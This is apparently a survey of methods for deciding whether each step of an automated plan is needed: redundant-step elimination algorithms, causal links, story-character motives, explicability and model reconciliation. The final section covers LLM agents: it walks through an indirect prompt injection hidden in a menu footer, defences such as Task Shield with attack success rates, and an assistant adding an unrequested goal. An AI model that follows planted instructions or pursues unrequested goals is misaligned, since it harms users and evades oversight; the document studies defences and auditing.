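In the daily planner's donut example, the baker supplies either maple-glazed donuts or strawberry ones with a coupon for a free milkshake, and the user's route to work under the policy depends on which kind arrives. One security guard accepts only the maple-glazed donuts, while another accepts the strawberry ones only with a cup of coffee. Ordering donuts is well-justified because the user needs the delivery in both cases.

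This standard is so demanding that if the donuts mattered on only one of the two routes, the order would not be well-justified, even though a user who skipped it would sometimes be stuck. Sreedharan and colleagues leave weaker definitions, such as requiring an action to be necessary on at least one route, to later work. They also point out that a policy can reach its goal without containing any well-justified action. A plan that achieves everything twice also reaches its goal without containing a well-justified action.

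They applied the test to policies that an existing planner, PRP, had produced for 61 standard problems.

| Set of problems | Problems | Well-justified choices of action | Average time per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 15 | 99.8% | 1.3 s |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 8 | 75.3% | 2.1 s |
| Tireworld | 15 | 94.4% | 1.3 s |
| Zenotravel | 14 | 98.2% | 2.3 s |
| Triangle Tireworld | 9 | 100% | 81.5 s |

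Sreedharan and colleagues take the figures below 100% as a sign that the planner could produce better policies. These figures probably overstate the waste, because an action that is useful on only some routes counts as unjustified. The long average time for Triangle Tireworld comes mainly from its last four problems, the largest of which had close to 400,000 facts. The first five problems took 6.7 seconds on average.

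### Required causal links

A reviewer can know that a plan fails without a step and still not know what the step contributes. A causal link shows the contribution, but even a redundant step can have causal links. Olz and Bercher therefore doubt that a chain of links is a very useful explanation for a step the plan could do without, and they recommend removing redundant steps first.

Sreedharan and colleagues instead use only required causal links, those whose fact no other earlier step could have supplied. In the assistant's plan, the links from build-report and delete-archive are required, but the link from log-in-again to publish is not. Every well-justified step has at least one required link, because removing the step would leave a needed fact missing.

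In a policy, different runs may use an action's result in different ways, so the link leads from the action to a fact rather than to a particular later step. The fact must occur in every run that reaches the goal, it must be required by some later action or by the goal, and it must be unreachable without the action. Sreedharan and colleagues choose a qualifying fact that no other qualifying fact has to precede. In the donut example, neither kind of donut qualifies, because each appears on only one route. The link from the order therefore leads to the fact that a security guard has accepted a bribe.

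To find such a fact, they reuse the problem with two copies and replace the goal with each candidate fact in turn. If the problem becomes unsolvable, the fact depends on the action. To extend the link into a chain, they stop every action from making the first fact true in the usable copy and check whether the next fact is now out of reach. Finding the candidates is less exact, because most existing methods work on a simplified problem in which actions never make facts false. These methods can miss candidates, so the link may skip the nearest fact, but the fact it leads to does depend on the action.

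Checking for required links misses the same unnecessary steps as removing one step at a time. Only lock-site makes "locked" true, and once the site is locked, only unlock-site can make "unlocked" true again. Every link from lock-site through unlock-site and publish to the goal is therefore required. A reviewer who reads only this chain will find nothing wrong with it, because the chain doesn't show that the site was unlocked to begin with.

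## Algorithms that remove redundant steps, and what they find

Tests that remove one step at a time don't detect that lock-site and unlock-site are redundant, so a practical program has to remove steps in groups. Planning researchers wrote such programs mainly to shorten plans. They tested the programs on plans from fast planners, which look for any valid plan without guaranteeing that it is short. The results therefore also show how many useless steps a planner produces when given only the stated goal.

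### Action Elimination

In 2010 Nakhost and Müller reinvented Fink and Yang's greedy test for simple sequences under the name Action Elimination. Their program goes through the steps once, from first to last.

Nakhost and Müller tested Action Elimination on four domains (standard sets of problems) from the 2004 International Planning Competition. They scored each plan by dividing the cost of the best plan in any of their experiments by the plan's own cost, so the best plan scored one. Action Elimination raised the total score of the planner ARVAND from 81 to 110, but raised the score of another planner, FF, only from 111.6 to 113.1. ARVAND's plans for satellite observations had contained many unnecessary steps. On problems from the 2008 competition, one pass of the algorithm took less than a second on average.

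Action Elimination deletes the first removable group of actions it finds, even if deleting a different group would leave a shorter plan. Balyo, Chrpa and Kilani (2014), in *On Different Strategies for Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans*, give the example of a traveller on a circular road who wants to get from the first place to the last, which is next to it. With ten places, the plan is to go straight to the last place, return, and then take nine moves round the other way. Action Elimination tests the plan without its first move. The return move can't run, but the other nine still reach the goal, so the algorithm deletes the first two moves. None of the remaining nine can be removed, although the first move alone would have been enough.

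Balyo and colleagues therefore propose Greedy Action Elimination, which tests every step before deleting anything and then deletes the group with the highest total cost. Without the return move, the traveller stays at the last place and none of the nine later moves can run. These ten moves form the highest-cost group, so the algorithm deletes them and leaves the direct route. It takes longer to run, O(n³·p) instead of O(n²·p), where n is the number of steps and p the largest number of preconditions or effects of any action. It still can't find groups like the one in Nakhost and Müller's four-step plan, where every step passes its test.

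### Inverse actions and cycles

A method that needs less computation looks for a step that undoes an earlier one. Chrpa, McCluskey and Osborne (2012) call such steps inverse actions (for example, lock-site and unlock-site), and their program removes both if no step in between depends on the first. According to Salerno and colleagues, Med and Chrpa (2022) later extended this method from pairs to action cycles, which are groups of steps that can be removed without changing the state after the last of them. The steps in a cycle needn't be next to each other.

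Removing a cycle always leaves a valid plan, since the remaining steps continue from the same state. But Salerno and colleagues show that it can rule out a better reduction. Their example has three variables, which we can picture as switches that are all off at the start and must all be on at the end. Each step has a cost of one.

| Step | Needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | switches 1 and 2 off | both on |
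| 2 | switches 1 and 2 on | both off |
| 3 | switch 1 off | switch 1 on |
| 4 | switch 3 off | switch 3 on |
| 5 | switch 2 off | switch 2 on |

Steps 1 and 2 form a cycle, because all three switches are off again after step 2. Removing them leaves steps 3, 4 and 5, each of which is now necessary. The minimal reduction, the lowest-cost plan that deletions alone can produce, is steps 1 and 4. Step 1 turns on the first two switches together, so steps 3 and 5 are unnecessary.

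Action Elimination makes the same mistake. It first tries removing step 1, finds that step 2 can't run without it, and deletes both. The greedy version also tries starting with step 2, which would remove steps 2, 3 and 5. It deletes this larger group instead, leaving the two-step plan.

### Removal as a logic problem

Balyo and colleagues translate the plan into a MaxSAT problem to be certain of finding the minimal reduction. Like the 3-SAT puzzle, a MaxSAT problem consists of clauses about variables that are true or false. The solver looks for an assignment of true and false values that satisfies every hard clause and maximizes the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses, each of which has its own weight.

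The translation has one variable, keep(i), for each step i. It also has a variable link(j, f, i) for every earlier step j that could supply a fact f to step i. The initial state counts as step 0, and the goal as a final step that always stays. The clauses are as follows:

1. If keep(i) is true, then for each precondition f of step i at least one link(j, f, i) is true.
2. If link(j, f, i) is true, then keep(j) is true, unless j is the initial state.
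3. If link(j, f, i) is true, then keep(k) is false for every step k between j and i that makes f false.
4. For each goal fact, at least one link to the goal is true.
5. Soft clause: keep(i) is false. Its weight is the cost of step i.

The link variables represent causal links, and the third clause rules out threats. In a partial-order plan, adding an ordering constraint can remove a threat, but here the order is fixed, so the threatening step must be deleted.

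In the assistant's plan, publish can get "unlocked" from the initial state or from unlock-site. If it uses the initial state, the third clause excludes lock-site, and unlock-site must then be removed too because nothing supplies "locked". If publish uses unlock-site, both steps stay. The first choice satisfies two more soft clauses, so the solver selects it. The solver also removes log-in-again and email-staff, which leaves build-report, delete-archive and publish. If some steps have zero weight, the solver may leave them in because removing them doesn't improve the score, so Balyo and colleagues run a second round in which every step counts equally.

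The comparison used problems from the 2011 competition. Three planners, Fast Downward, Metric FF and Madagascar, ran for up to ten minutes per problem, configured to ignore plan quality. The table gives four cases in which the methods differed clearly. Its last four columns show the total cost each method removed.

| Planner and domain | Cost of all plans | Inverse pairs | Action Elimination | Greedy version | MaxSAT |
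|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madagascar, Elevators | 117,641 | 7,014 | 24,096 | 24,728 | 28,933 |
| Madagascar, Transport | 20,496 | 4,222 | 6,928 | 7,507 | 7,736 |
| Fast Downward, Barman | 7,763 | 436 | 753 | 780 | 926 |
| Fast Downward, Sokoban | 1,239 | 0 | 58 | 58 | 102 |

Most of the 26 combinations of planner and domain showed no such gap. Action Elimination matched the MaxSAT result in 18 of them, and the greedy version did so in 21. The guarantee also usually took little time, averaging less than two seconds per plan everywhere except in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where 17 plans from Fast Downward took 250 seconds.

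### Removal as a planning task

Choosing which steps of a plan to keep so that it still leads from the initial state to the goal is itself a planning problem. Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp give that problem to an ordinary planner in *Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans using Classical Planning*, a 2023 conference paper. Their new task has a counter for the position in the old plan and two actions for each old step. One carries out the step at its usual cost and moves the counter forward. The other, a skip action, only moves the counter forward and has zero cost. An optimal planner, which guarantees a lowest-cost plan, then returns a minimal reduction.

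For the assistant's plan, the new task has 14 actions, and its lowest-cost solution is to carry out two steps, skip three, publish, and skip the email. Zero-cost steps again need special treatment, and here the program gives each of them a small cost and scales up the other costs, so that dropping one step that already had a cost always lowers the total more than dropping all the zero-cost ones.

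A plan of n steps still has 2ⁿ combinations of steps to keep or skip, but a program can identify many of the steps that must stay in advance. A step that belongs to every plan reduction is called a plan action landmark. Identifying all of them is coNP-complete, but a simple backward search finds many. For example, only publish makes "published" true, so it has to stay. Publish needs "report" and "space", and only one step supplies each, so build-report and delete-archive have to stay too. The search can't determine whether log-in-again or unlock-site has to stay, because the facts they make true also hold in the initial state.

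Salerno and colleagues extend the search by using the effects of landmarks already found. Suppose delete-archive, which has to stay in the plan, also logged the assistant out. The initial "logged-in" could then never last until publish, so only log-in-again could supply it, which would make that step a landmark too.

At the other extreme are always-redundant actions, which belong to no perfectly justified reduction. The simplest to detect, such as email-staff, are steps whose effects neither the goal nor any later step needs, and steps whose effects only such steps need. This test is stricter than backward justification, which links each needed fact only to the last step that produces it. If the assistant starts logged out and logs in twice, the first login has no causal link, but it is not always redundant because it would suffice if the second were removed.

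Once the three landmarks are fixed and the email step is removed, only lock-site, unlock-site and log-in-again are undecided. The planner then has 8 combinations to consider instead of 128.

In their longer 2025 article, Salerno and colleagues tested 700 plans from five planners that aim to find a single plan as fast as possible. The problems came from the 2014 and 2018 competitions, and each reduction had a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. The planning method solved 683 cases without landmarks and 688 with them, and MaxSAT solved 687. Landmarks helped because on average they made up over 85% of a plan's steps. In five of the 17 domains every step was a landmark, which proves before any search begins that the plan has nothing to remove. Versions of the task that could skip or carry out several steps at once did worse because they needed more actions or more effects per action.

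Including the time to build the task, planning was faster than MaxSAT in 608 cases and slower in 77. MaxSAT did better in Termes, a domain in which robots build towers, where only 28% of steps were landmarks. In the 2023 tests, MaxSAT took 368 seconds for the Termes plans that every method solved, while the planning method with landmarks took 978 seconds.

MaxSAT has trouble with long plans in which many steps supply and destroy the same fact. To show this, Salerno and colleagues changed Visit All, a domain where an agent must visit every cell of a grid, so that each move used up the fuel and the agent had to refuel before the next. Any earlier refuelling could supply any later move, and every move in between threatened that causal link. In the worst case, the number of clauses in the MaxSAT encoding grows with the cube of the plan's length. MaxSAT ran out of memory on every problem before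 all the clauses had been generated, while the planning method solved every problem.

A reviewer who needs a quick answer can therefore start with the greedy version of Action Elimination, which is usually right. The planning method is better if the answer has to be exact, particularly for long plans with many landmarks.

### Partial-order plans

All these methods keep the remaining steps in their original order. To check a proposed set of deletions from a sequence, a program only has to run the remaining steps. In a partial-order plan, it may also have to add orderings to repair the plan, and Olz and Bercher proved that this makes the problem NP-complete even when deleting a single step. Such repairs come up when people edit plans by hand, as in the planning system for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

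The hard part is combining the new causal links. Every precondition that has lost its producer needs another one, and each new link adds ordering constraints. Two links that work separately may together require one step to come both before and after another. For their proof, Olz and Bercher devise a puzzle about a network of arrows in which some points are paired. The solver must break every loop by deleting at most one point from each pair. They show that this puzzle is NP-complete and translate it into a plan that needs repair, so a fast method for repairing plans would also solve the puzzle quickly.

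In *Optimal Partial-Order Plan Relaxation via MaxSAT*, Muise, Beck and McIlraith (2016) choose which steps to delete and how to order the rest at the same time. Their encoding has variables for kept steps, causal links, and "step i comes before step j". The hard clauses require that the orderings contain no loop, that every precondition of a kept step has a causal link, and that any kept step that could break a link comes before the link's producer or after its consumer. The soft clauses reward each deleted step and each omitted ordering, with the aim of minimizing first the total cost of the kept steps and then the number of orderings.

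Noor and Siddiqui (2026) give the weights in *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution*. For a plan with |O| steps, each ordering left out has weight 1, and each deleted step has a weight equal to its cost plus |O|² + 1, so one deletion outweighs all the orderings combined. If all steps cost the same, these weights give the lowest-cost plan. If costs differ, they may not, because the constant is added once per step and the solver can therefore keep one step of cost 3 instead of two steps of cost 1.

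Removing steps can also make the order less flexible. The assistant's original plan left 14 of 21 pairs of steps unordered, a flex of two thirds. In the reduced plan, build-report and delete-archive must both come before publish, so only one of three pairs is unordered and flex falls to one third. Muise and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between removing steps and keeping the order flexible. Their experiments measure only the orderings, so they don't show how well the encoding removes steps. The encoding also has trouble with plans of more than 200 steps, while Salerno and colleagues reduced sequences of over 3,000 steps within seconds.

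### Redundant steps in ordinary plans

The five planners in the 2025 experiments differed widely in how many redundant steps they produced. The second column of the table gives each planner's average over the domains where it found plans.

| Planner | Average share of redundant steps | Highest share in one domain | Plans in that domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerberus | 2% | 8% (Floortile) | 20 |
| LAMA | 4% | 18% (Barman) | 19 |
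| BFWS | 4% | 40% (Termes) | 6 |
| Madagascar | 12% | 57% (Data Network) | 4 |
| YAHSP3 | 23% | 55% (Hiking) | 5 |

Salerno and colleagues single out the last two rows as extreme cases, though their introduction gives Madagascar's figure as 50%. Both rows are based on a few plans. The average share across all plans in the comparison is about 5%.

The share of plans with at least one redundant step matters more to someone who audits plans. In the 2023 experiments, Salerno and colleagues could reduce the cost of 283 of the 700 plans by deleting steps, typically by about 5%. An auditor who stopped every plan with a costly redundant step would have stopped about two plans in five, although none of the planners had any goal except the stated one. If one plan in a hundred did have a hidden purpose, and all such plans contained a redundant step, only about one in forty of the stopped plans would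 have a hidden purpose.

Redundant steps can have innocent causes, such as haste or revision of the plan. In an example from Noor and Siddiqui, a lift carries one passenger, then moves down a floor to collect a second. If the planner then gives the second passenger to another lift, the first lift still moves down, for no reason. Nakhost and Müller saw the same effect when they combined Action Elimination with a search for shortcuts. When a shortcut replaced part of the plan, the earlier steps that had prepared for that part remained.

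How surprising a redundant step is therefore depends on the planner and the task. In Floortile, a domain about robots that paint floor tiles, 44 of 47 plans had redundant steps that added to the plan's cost, but none of the 53 plans in Open Stacks did. A redundant step in Open Stacks would deserve a closer look. But it may be unclear which step to question. In the example with the switches, cycle removal drops steps 1 and 2, whereas the minimal reduction drops steps 2, 3 and 5.

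Always-redundant steps avoid that ambiguity and are much rarer. Salerno and colleagues found that the simple test flagged only 0.7% of steps. They then kept the same plans but deleted some of the goals, to imitate someone who reuses an old plan for a smaller job. The share of steps flagged rose to 12% with three quarters of the goals left, 24% with half and 41% with a quarter. An auditor who knows only some of a planner's goals is also looking at a plan made for more goals than the ones listed. An always-redundant step is thus better evidence of an unstated goal than redundancy in general, although the user may simply have forgotten to mention the goal.

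The test can also miss almost all unnecessary steps. With a quarter of the goals left, it flagged 93% of steps in one domain but 0.5% in Visit All. Each move in Visit All takes the agent to the cell where the next move begins, so even a detour to a cell no longer in the goal supplies a fact that a later step needs.

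## The view that a step needs a motive or an explanation someone accepts

Causal chains and removal tests judge a step by what it contributes to the plan's outcome. On another view, a step must also make sense as an action of the person or machine that performs it. Researchers have developed this view for computer-generated stories, where characters need motives, and for robots, where the people watching need to see what each action is for.

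### Motives in story planning

A program can plot a story by treating it as a plan, with the events as steps and the author's chosen ending as the goal. Riedl and Young (2014), in *Narrative Planning*, give the example of a princess, a king and a knight who live in a castle with a tower. The author wants the king to end up dead and the princess locked in the tower. An ordinary planner may return this plan:

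1. The princess kills the king.
2. The princess locks herself in the tower.

Each step achieves half of the goal, so the plan is perfectly justified, but nothing explains why the princess does either thing. Riedl and Young compare it with a longer story:

1. The knight and the princess fall in love.
2. The king asks her to marry him.
3. She turns him down.
4. He imprisons her in the tower.
5. The knight kills him.

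The last two steps alone would bring about the ending. A removal test would therefore delete the first three steps, which explain the last two, unless the action descriptions make a motive a precondition of locking someone up or killing them.

Riedl and Young's planner, IPOCL, therefore separates the author's goal from the goals of the characters. It treats an intention as a fact, such as "the knight intends the king to be dead", which an action can make true. Every deliberate action must belong to a frame of commitment, a set of steps that one character takes to fulfil one intention. Haslum (2014), in a research note also titled *Narrative Planning*, sums up the requirements:

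1. The character with the intention performs every step in the frame.
2. The final step achieves what the character intends.
3. A motivating step, which comes before the whole frame, gives the character the intention.
4. A chain of links leads from every other step in the frame to the final one.

A motivational link runs from the motivating step to each step in the frame. It records why the character wants to act, whereas a causal link records what makes the action possible. Accidents and involuntary reactions, such as falling in love, need no motive. Any other step that belongs to no frame is an orphan, and IPOCL rejects any plan that contains an orphan.

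The chains in the fourth requirement can include motivational links, so one character can act through another. In a second example from Riedl and Young, the author's goal is for the story to end with a corrupt President. A villain who wants control over the President pays a bribe, and that step achieves both goals. To get the money, the villain coerces a hero into wanting to hand it over. The hero could have handed it over without being coerced, so no causal link starts at the coercion. The coercion contributes to the bribe only by giving the hero a motive.

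For a single character, the fourth requirement amounts to backward justification, with the character's intention in place of the goal. So if the user's request gives the office assistant the intention to have the report published, email-staff is the only orphan. If a manager had earlier told the assistant to keep staff informed, email-staff would have a motive too, even though the plan's goal and the effects of its steps would be the same.

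### Tracking motives with an ordinary planner

Haslum shows that an ordinary planner can enforce these requirements if we translate the problem first. The translation makes a separate version of each action for each intention it might serve. It also adds facts that record whether a character has used what an earlier action achieved. These "justified" facts are all true at the start, and the goal requires them all to be true at the end.

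Haslum's example is a story that Riedl and Young based on Aladdin. A dragon has a magic lamp, and King Jafar orders Aladdin, a loyal knight, to get it for him. The translation then works as follows:

1. Aladdin slays the dragon as a step towards Jafar having the lamp. "The dragon is dead" becomes unjustified.
2. Aladdin takes the lamp from the dead dragon for the same purpose. This uses the dragon's death, which becomes justified again, but now "Aladdin has the lamp" is unjustified.
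3. Aladdin gives Jafar the lamp. This uses Aladdin's possession of the lamp and fulfils the intention, so nothing Aladdin did remains unjustified.

If Aladdin killed the dragon and went home, one fact would stay unjustified and the plan would be invalid. Jafar's order also needs a justification, and he provides it by using the lamp to summon the genie inside.

Haslum proves that every plan for the translated problem meets the four requirements, provided each action changes every fact it affects. That condition rules out log-in-again, which changes nothing, but lock-site and unlock-site still pass. An ordinary planner solved the Aladdin problem in about 45 seconds. IPOCL had needed 12.3 hours, although it spent all but about 40 minutes reclaiming computer memory.

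A second, simpler translation makes characters form intentions by planning ahead, but doesn't make them check later that their plans still work. If a thief steals the lamp while Aladdin is travelling to the dragon, Aladdin still has to slay the dragon, because the plan must not end with an unfulfilled intention. The killing entered the plan because of a recorded motive that no longer justifies it.

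Wang and Kreminski (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, used Haslum's first translation to check stories planned by language models. On the Aladdin problem, OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in 15, while four other models never succeeded. Most of o1's failed plans were causally sound but contained actions without a valid motive. In one, Aladdin kills the dragon because it seems threatening, then takes the lamp and casts a spell for no established reason. Much stronger models have since replaced these, but the failures show that a causally sound plan can still include steps that no character has a motive to take.

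The requirement also rules out plans in which a character tries something, fails and tries something else, because every step has to contribute to an intention that the character eventually fulfils. A reviewer who applied this requirement to a record of an agent's actions would flag every honest failed attempt.

A planner may also choose a motive after it has chosen the action. IPOCL adds the bribe because the ending needs a corrupt President, and only then picks one of the bribe's four effects as the villain's reason. The villain's wish to control the President is part of the initial state. Riedl and Young found that readers, too, tended to accept a motive whenever nothing in the story contradicted it. They had 32 students read an Aladdin story, either from IPOCL or from a conventional planner, and rate answers to questions about why characters acted as they did. On a scale from 1 to 4,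 answers that a psychological model classed as good averaged 3.20 for the IPOCL story and 2.99 for the other, a difference just short of statistical significance. Poor answers averaged 1.19 and 1.30, a significant difference. But the IPOCL story was longer and stated some motives outright.

### Explicability

Someone watching a robot has to infer what its actions are for. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, assume that people do this by assigning each action to a task. The observer knows the robot's goal, sees the actions one at a time and labels each with the task or tasks it seems to serve. An action without a label is inexplicable, and the plan's explicability is the share of actions that have one:

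explicability = labelled actions / all actions

In their example, a rover has to put a resource into storage and observe two locations. After the rover picks up the resource, the observer expects it to head for the storage area. It goes elsewhere, which could still be on the way to an observation point, but then it moves straight back. The observer leaves the move back unlabelled.

The score depends on the observer as well as the plan. A reviewer who sees a purpose only in build-report, delete-archive and publish would give the assistant's plan 3/7, or 0.43. Another reviewer might regard locking a site during maintenance as a normal precaution, see a purpose in lock-site and unlock-site too, and give the plan 5/7, or 0.71.

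For simulations, Zhang and colleagues replaced the observer with a program. Its main rule leaves an action unlabelled if the action does not shorten the plan still needed to reach the known goal. They gave the rover extra places to visit outside the known goal, and these hidden goals produced the unexplained detours. In the assistant's plan, the rule would leave lock-site, log-in-again and email-staff unlabelled. It would not do so for unlock-site, because once the site is locked, unlocking it brings publication closer.

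Zhang and colleagues also tested the measure on people. Thirteen participants watched videos of a robot building towers from blocks and labelled two plans for each of eight problems. One plan was optimal for the robot, and the other came from a planner that had learned from labelled examples to prefer explicable actions. Participants saw a purpose in 77.8% of the actions in the optimal plans and 97.3% of those in the learned planner's plans. They rated the optimal plans 6.92 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the learned planner's plans 9.65.

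The plans that took the least effort looked odd because participants could not tell which blocks were heavy and harder to lift. A robot that moved two light blocks to avoid lifting a heavy one seemed to be wasting effort. As long as every action takes some effort, a least-effort plan has no redundant steps, since removing one would reduce the total. More than a fifth of the labels were therefore missing from steps the plan needed. Zhang and colleagues had picked problems where this was likely to happen, so the rate of false alarms should be lower on ordinary tasks.

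### Model reconciliation

A robot can avoid such misunderstandings by choosing a plan that people expect, but that plan may be inefficient or impossible. It can instead keep its plan and correct the observer's picture of the world. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot called Fetch that has to carry a block to another place. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. Tucking looks pointless to an observer who doesn't know that the robot may topple if it moves with its arm out. To explain the step, the robot only has to tell the observer that a tucked arm is a precondition for moving.

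This method, model reconciliation, compares two descriptions of the same problem, the robot's and the observer's. They may differ in the initial facts, the goal, or the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. An explanation is a set of changes that bring the observer's description closer to the robot's. It is complete if the robot's plan π is then as cheap as any plan for the goal:

C(π, M) = C*(M)

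M is the observer's corrected description, C(π, M) is the cost of the plan according to M, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan according to M. A program searches possible sets of corrections for the smallest complete one. Causal-chain explanations, by contrast, assume that the user and the planner agree about what the actions do.

A complete explanation can fail when the observer learns more. Fetch also has to lower its torso before moving, and tucking its arm does this automatically. If we tell the observer that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking lowers it, the plan seems impossible to them. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true correction can undo it. In this case, it's enough to add that tucking lowers the torso.

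Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a mock rescue operation, in an empirical study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Rubble had changed the routes through a building, so the robot's map differed from its commander's. First, 22 students played the robot and each explained 12 routes by correcting a teammate's map. The 12 students with no limit on information mostly gave every difference between the maps, while the 10 asked to be brief mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. In both groups, more students thought map corrections were necessary than sufficient, and many added comments in words.

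Next, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available or only workable. They earned points for correct answers and received a small penalty for each explanation they requested. After an explanation, the great majority of their judgements were correct. But they asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already the best one on their own map, so people don't always recognise a good plan even when they have all the relevant facts.

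The robot had to take less efficient routes to avoid explanations. Its own best routes had an average plan cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 map corrections to explain. Compromise routes had a plan cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while routes that matched the commander's expectations needed none but had a plan cost of 16.

### Faults in the plan and gaps in the reviewer's knowledge

An unexplained step may therefore mean that the plan is faulty or that the reviewer is missing a fact, and the flag looks the same in both cases. Reconciliation can help tell them apart. If deleting the archive also ends the assistant's session, adding that fact to the reviewer's description shows why log-in-again is necessary. If the reviewer's description of the site was already accurate, no true correction will justify locking and unlocking it, so the plan is at fault.

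This works only if the corrections are true and someone can find the relevant ones. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot knows the observer's description of the problem. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) rejects this assumption as unrealistic for assistive robots, and uses a language model to predict from the user's question how the two descriptions differ. The planner's description can also be wrong. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which either side can correct the other.

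Truth is the harder condition to guarantee. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) gives a rescue example in which a teammate asks why someone is taking a roundabout route. Falsely saying that a door is blocked would explain the route more simply than the real reason. The commanders in the 2018 study received only true corrections, so their good results don't show that people would notice a false one.

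An experiment on exam problems suggests that they often wouldn't. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge a language model's answers to science and mathematics questions that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each group had 25 participants, and half of the answers were wrong.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
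|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the differences for wrong answers could be due to chance. Still, arguments for an answer did not make people better at rejecting wrong ones. A reviewer should therefore check the stated fact, such as whether deleting the archive ends the session, instead of judging how convincing the explanation sounds.

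A step may not belong in a plan even if the reviewer accepts a true explanation for it. Zhang and colleagues mention a robot that has to darken a room and breaks the light bulbs, which could take the least effort if it has trouble moving around. An owner who knows about the robot's limits would understand the plan but still rather keep the bulbs. *Explicability?* (2018) draws the same distinction between what people expect a machine to do and what they want it to do.

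The distinction matters most when the correction concerns the goal, which model reconciliation allows. The assistant could fully explain email-staff by disclosing that it also had the goal of informing the staff, but the user never asked for the email.

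## The view that every tool call must serve the user's request

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools, such as email or a file system. Each use of a tool is a tool call, which we can treat as one step of a plan. Some researchers who work on these agents hold that every step must contribute to something the user asked for, so a goal that the assistant adds for itself cannot justify email-staff.

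The main argument for this rule is that nobody has to list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) propose checking whether an action serves the user's task instead of whether it is harmful. In their example, a user asks for a summary of how to prepare spaghetti alla carbonara from a menu. The menu's footer contains an instruction to answer any question about one dish with recipes and cost breakdowns for all of them. A filter for harmful content would have no grounds to block this instruction. But an agent that follows it reveals information nobody requested, increases the user's costs and becomes hard to predict. Under the proposed test, the agent would reject the instruction because it contributes nothing to the summary of one dish.

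The rule also covers cases with no attacker. When a user asks for a bank balance, an agent may also fetch recent transactions and card details. Each extra call is closely related to the request and looks reasonable, but it exposes personal data that the answer doesn't need. A list of forbidden actions would be unlikely to include looking up transactions, because another user might ask for them.

### Scoring each instruction against the user's tasks

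To apply the rule, someone or something has to decide what counts as contributing. Task Shield, the safeguard that Jia and colleagues built, leaves this to a language model. Its target is indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, document or tool result that the agent will read. It works as follows:

1. Extract the tasks from the user's messages and keep them in a list.
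2. Extract every instruction from later messages, including the agent's own plans, its tool calls and the results that tools return.
3. Score each instruction from 0 to 1 for its contribution to each of the user's tasks.
4. Add up the instruction's scores.
5. If the total is zero, block the tool call or flag the instruction, and remind the agent of the user's tasks.

Jia and colleagues define contribution loosely. An instruction contributes to a task if it helps achieve that task, given the conversation so far. Unlike a causal link, this relation doesn't require a particular fact to connect the two. Checking which meeting rooms are free gets a high score when the user wants to book one, although the check changes nothing about the rooms. Searching recent files for "project budget" gets a medium score when the user wants to share the budget, because it is a sensible attempt that may fail.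 Causal links are poorly suited to steps that only gather information, and the rules for story characters exclude failed attempts.

This flexibility also lets a step pass with only a weak connection to the request. If an agent summarises an article and then proposes posting the summary on social media, the proposal should fail the test, and so should email-staff. Log-in-again would probably pass, since logging in is a normal step towards publishing and a model that reads only the conversation may have no evidence that the assistant is still logged in.

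Some requests also let a document determine the agent's tasks. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list that includes paying the electricity bill, then paying the bill serves the request, as Jia and colleagues intend. But by the same reasoning, anyone who can add an item to the list can give the agent a new task that counts as serving the request.

Task Shield was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. The strongest type of attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against an unprotected agent based on GPT-4o and in 2.1% with the shield. The shielded agent also completed more of the users' tasks under attack, 69.8% compared with 50.1% without the shield. A simpler defence, which restricted the agent beforehand to the tools its task seemed to require, let 6.8% of attacks through, and the agent completed 56.3% of the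 tasks.

These results date from 2024, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) notes that existing defences with near-zero reported attack success rates did not hold up in later tests where attackers could optimise against them. Its method keeps the purpose test but trains the model to apply it, using attacks that another model keeps varying. Under six adaptive attacks, the two trained models let through an average of 2.9% and 3.8% of attempts. The weakness may therefore lie more in how a model applies the test than in the test itself.

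### Showing the agent only the next tool it needs

A score between 0 and 1 gives a reviewer little to check. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, go back to preconditions and effects. They give each tool a contract that lists the facts it requires and the facts it produces, with an optional cost and risk level. Instead of judging calls that the agent has already proposed, their method, Causal Minimal Tool Filtering, controls which tools the agent can see. Before each step, it searches for a shortest path to the goal:

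1. If the goal already holds, show no tools.
2. Otherwise, put the current state in a queue with an empty path.
3. Take the first state from the queue. If the goal holds in it, show the agent the first tool on its path and stop.
4. If not, try every tool whose preconditions hold in that state, and add the facts it produces.
5. Put each new state at the end of the queue, along with the path that led to it.
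6. Repeat lines 3 to 5. If the queue runs out, show no tools.

The queue holds shorter paths ahead of longer ones, so the first path found is always a shortest one. After the agent calls the tool, the program updates the state and searches again.

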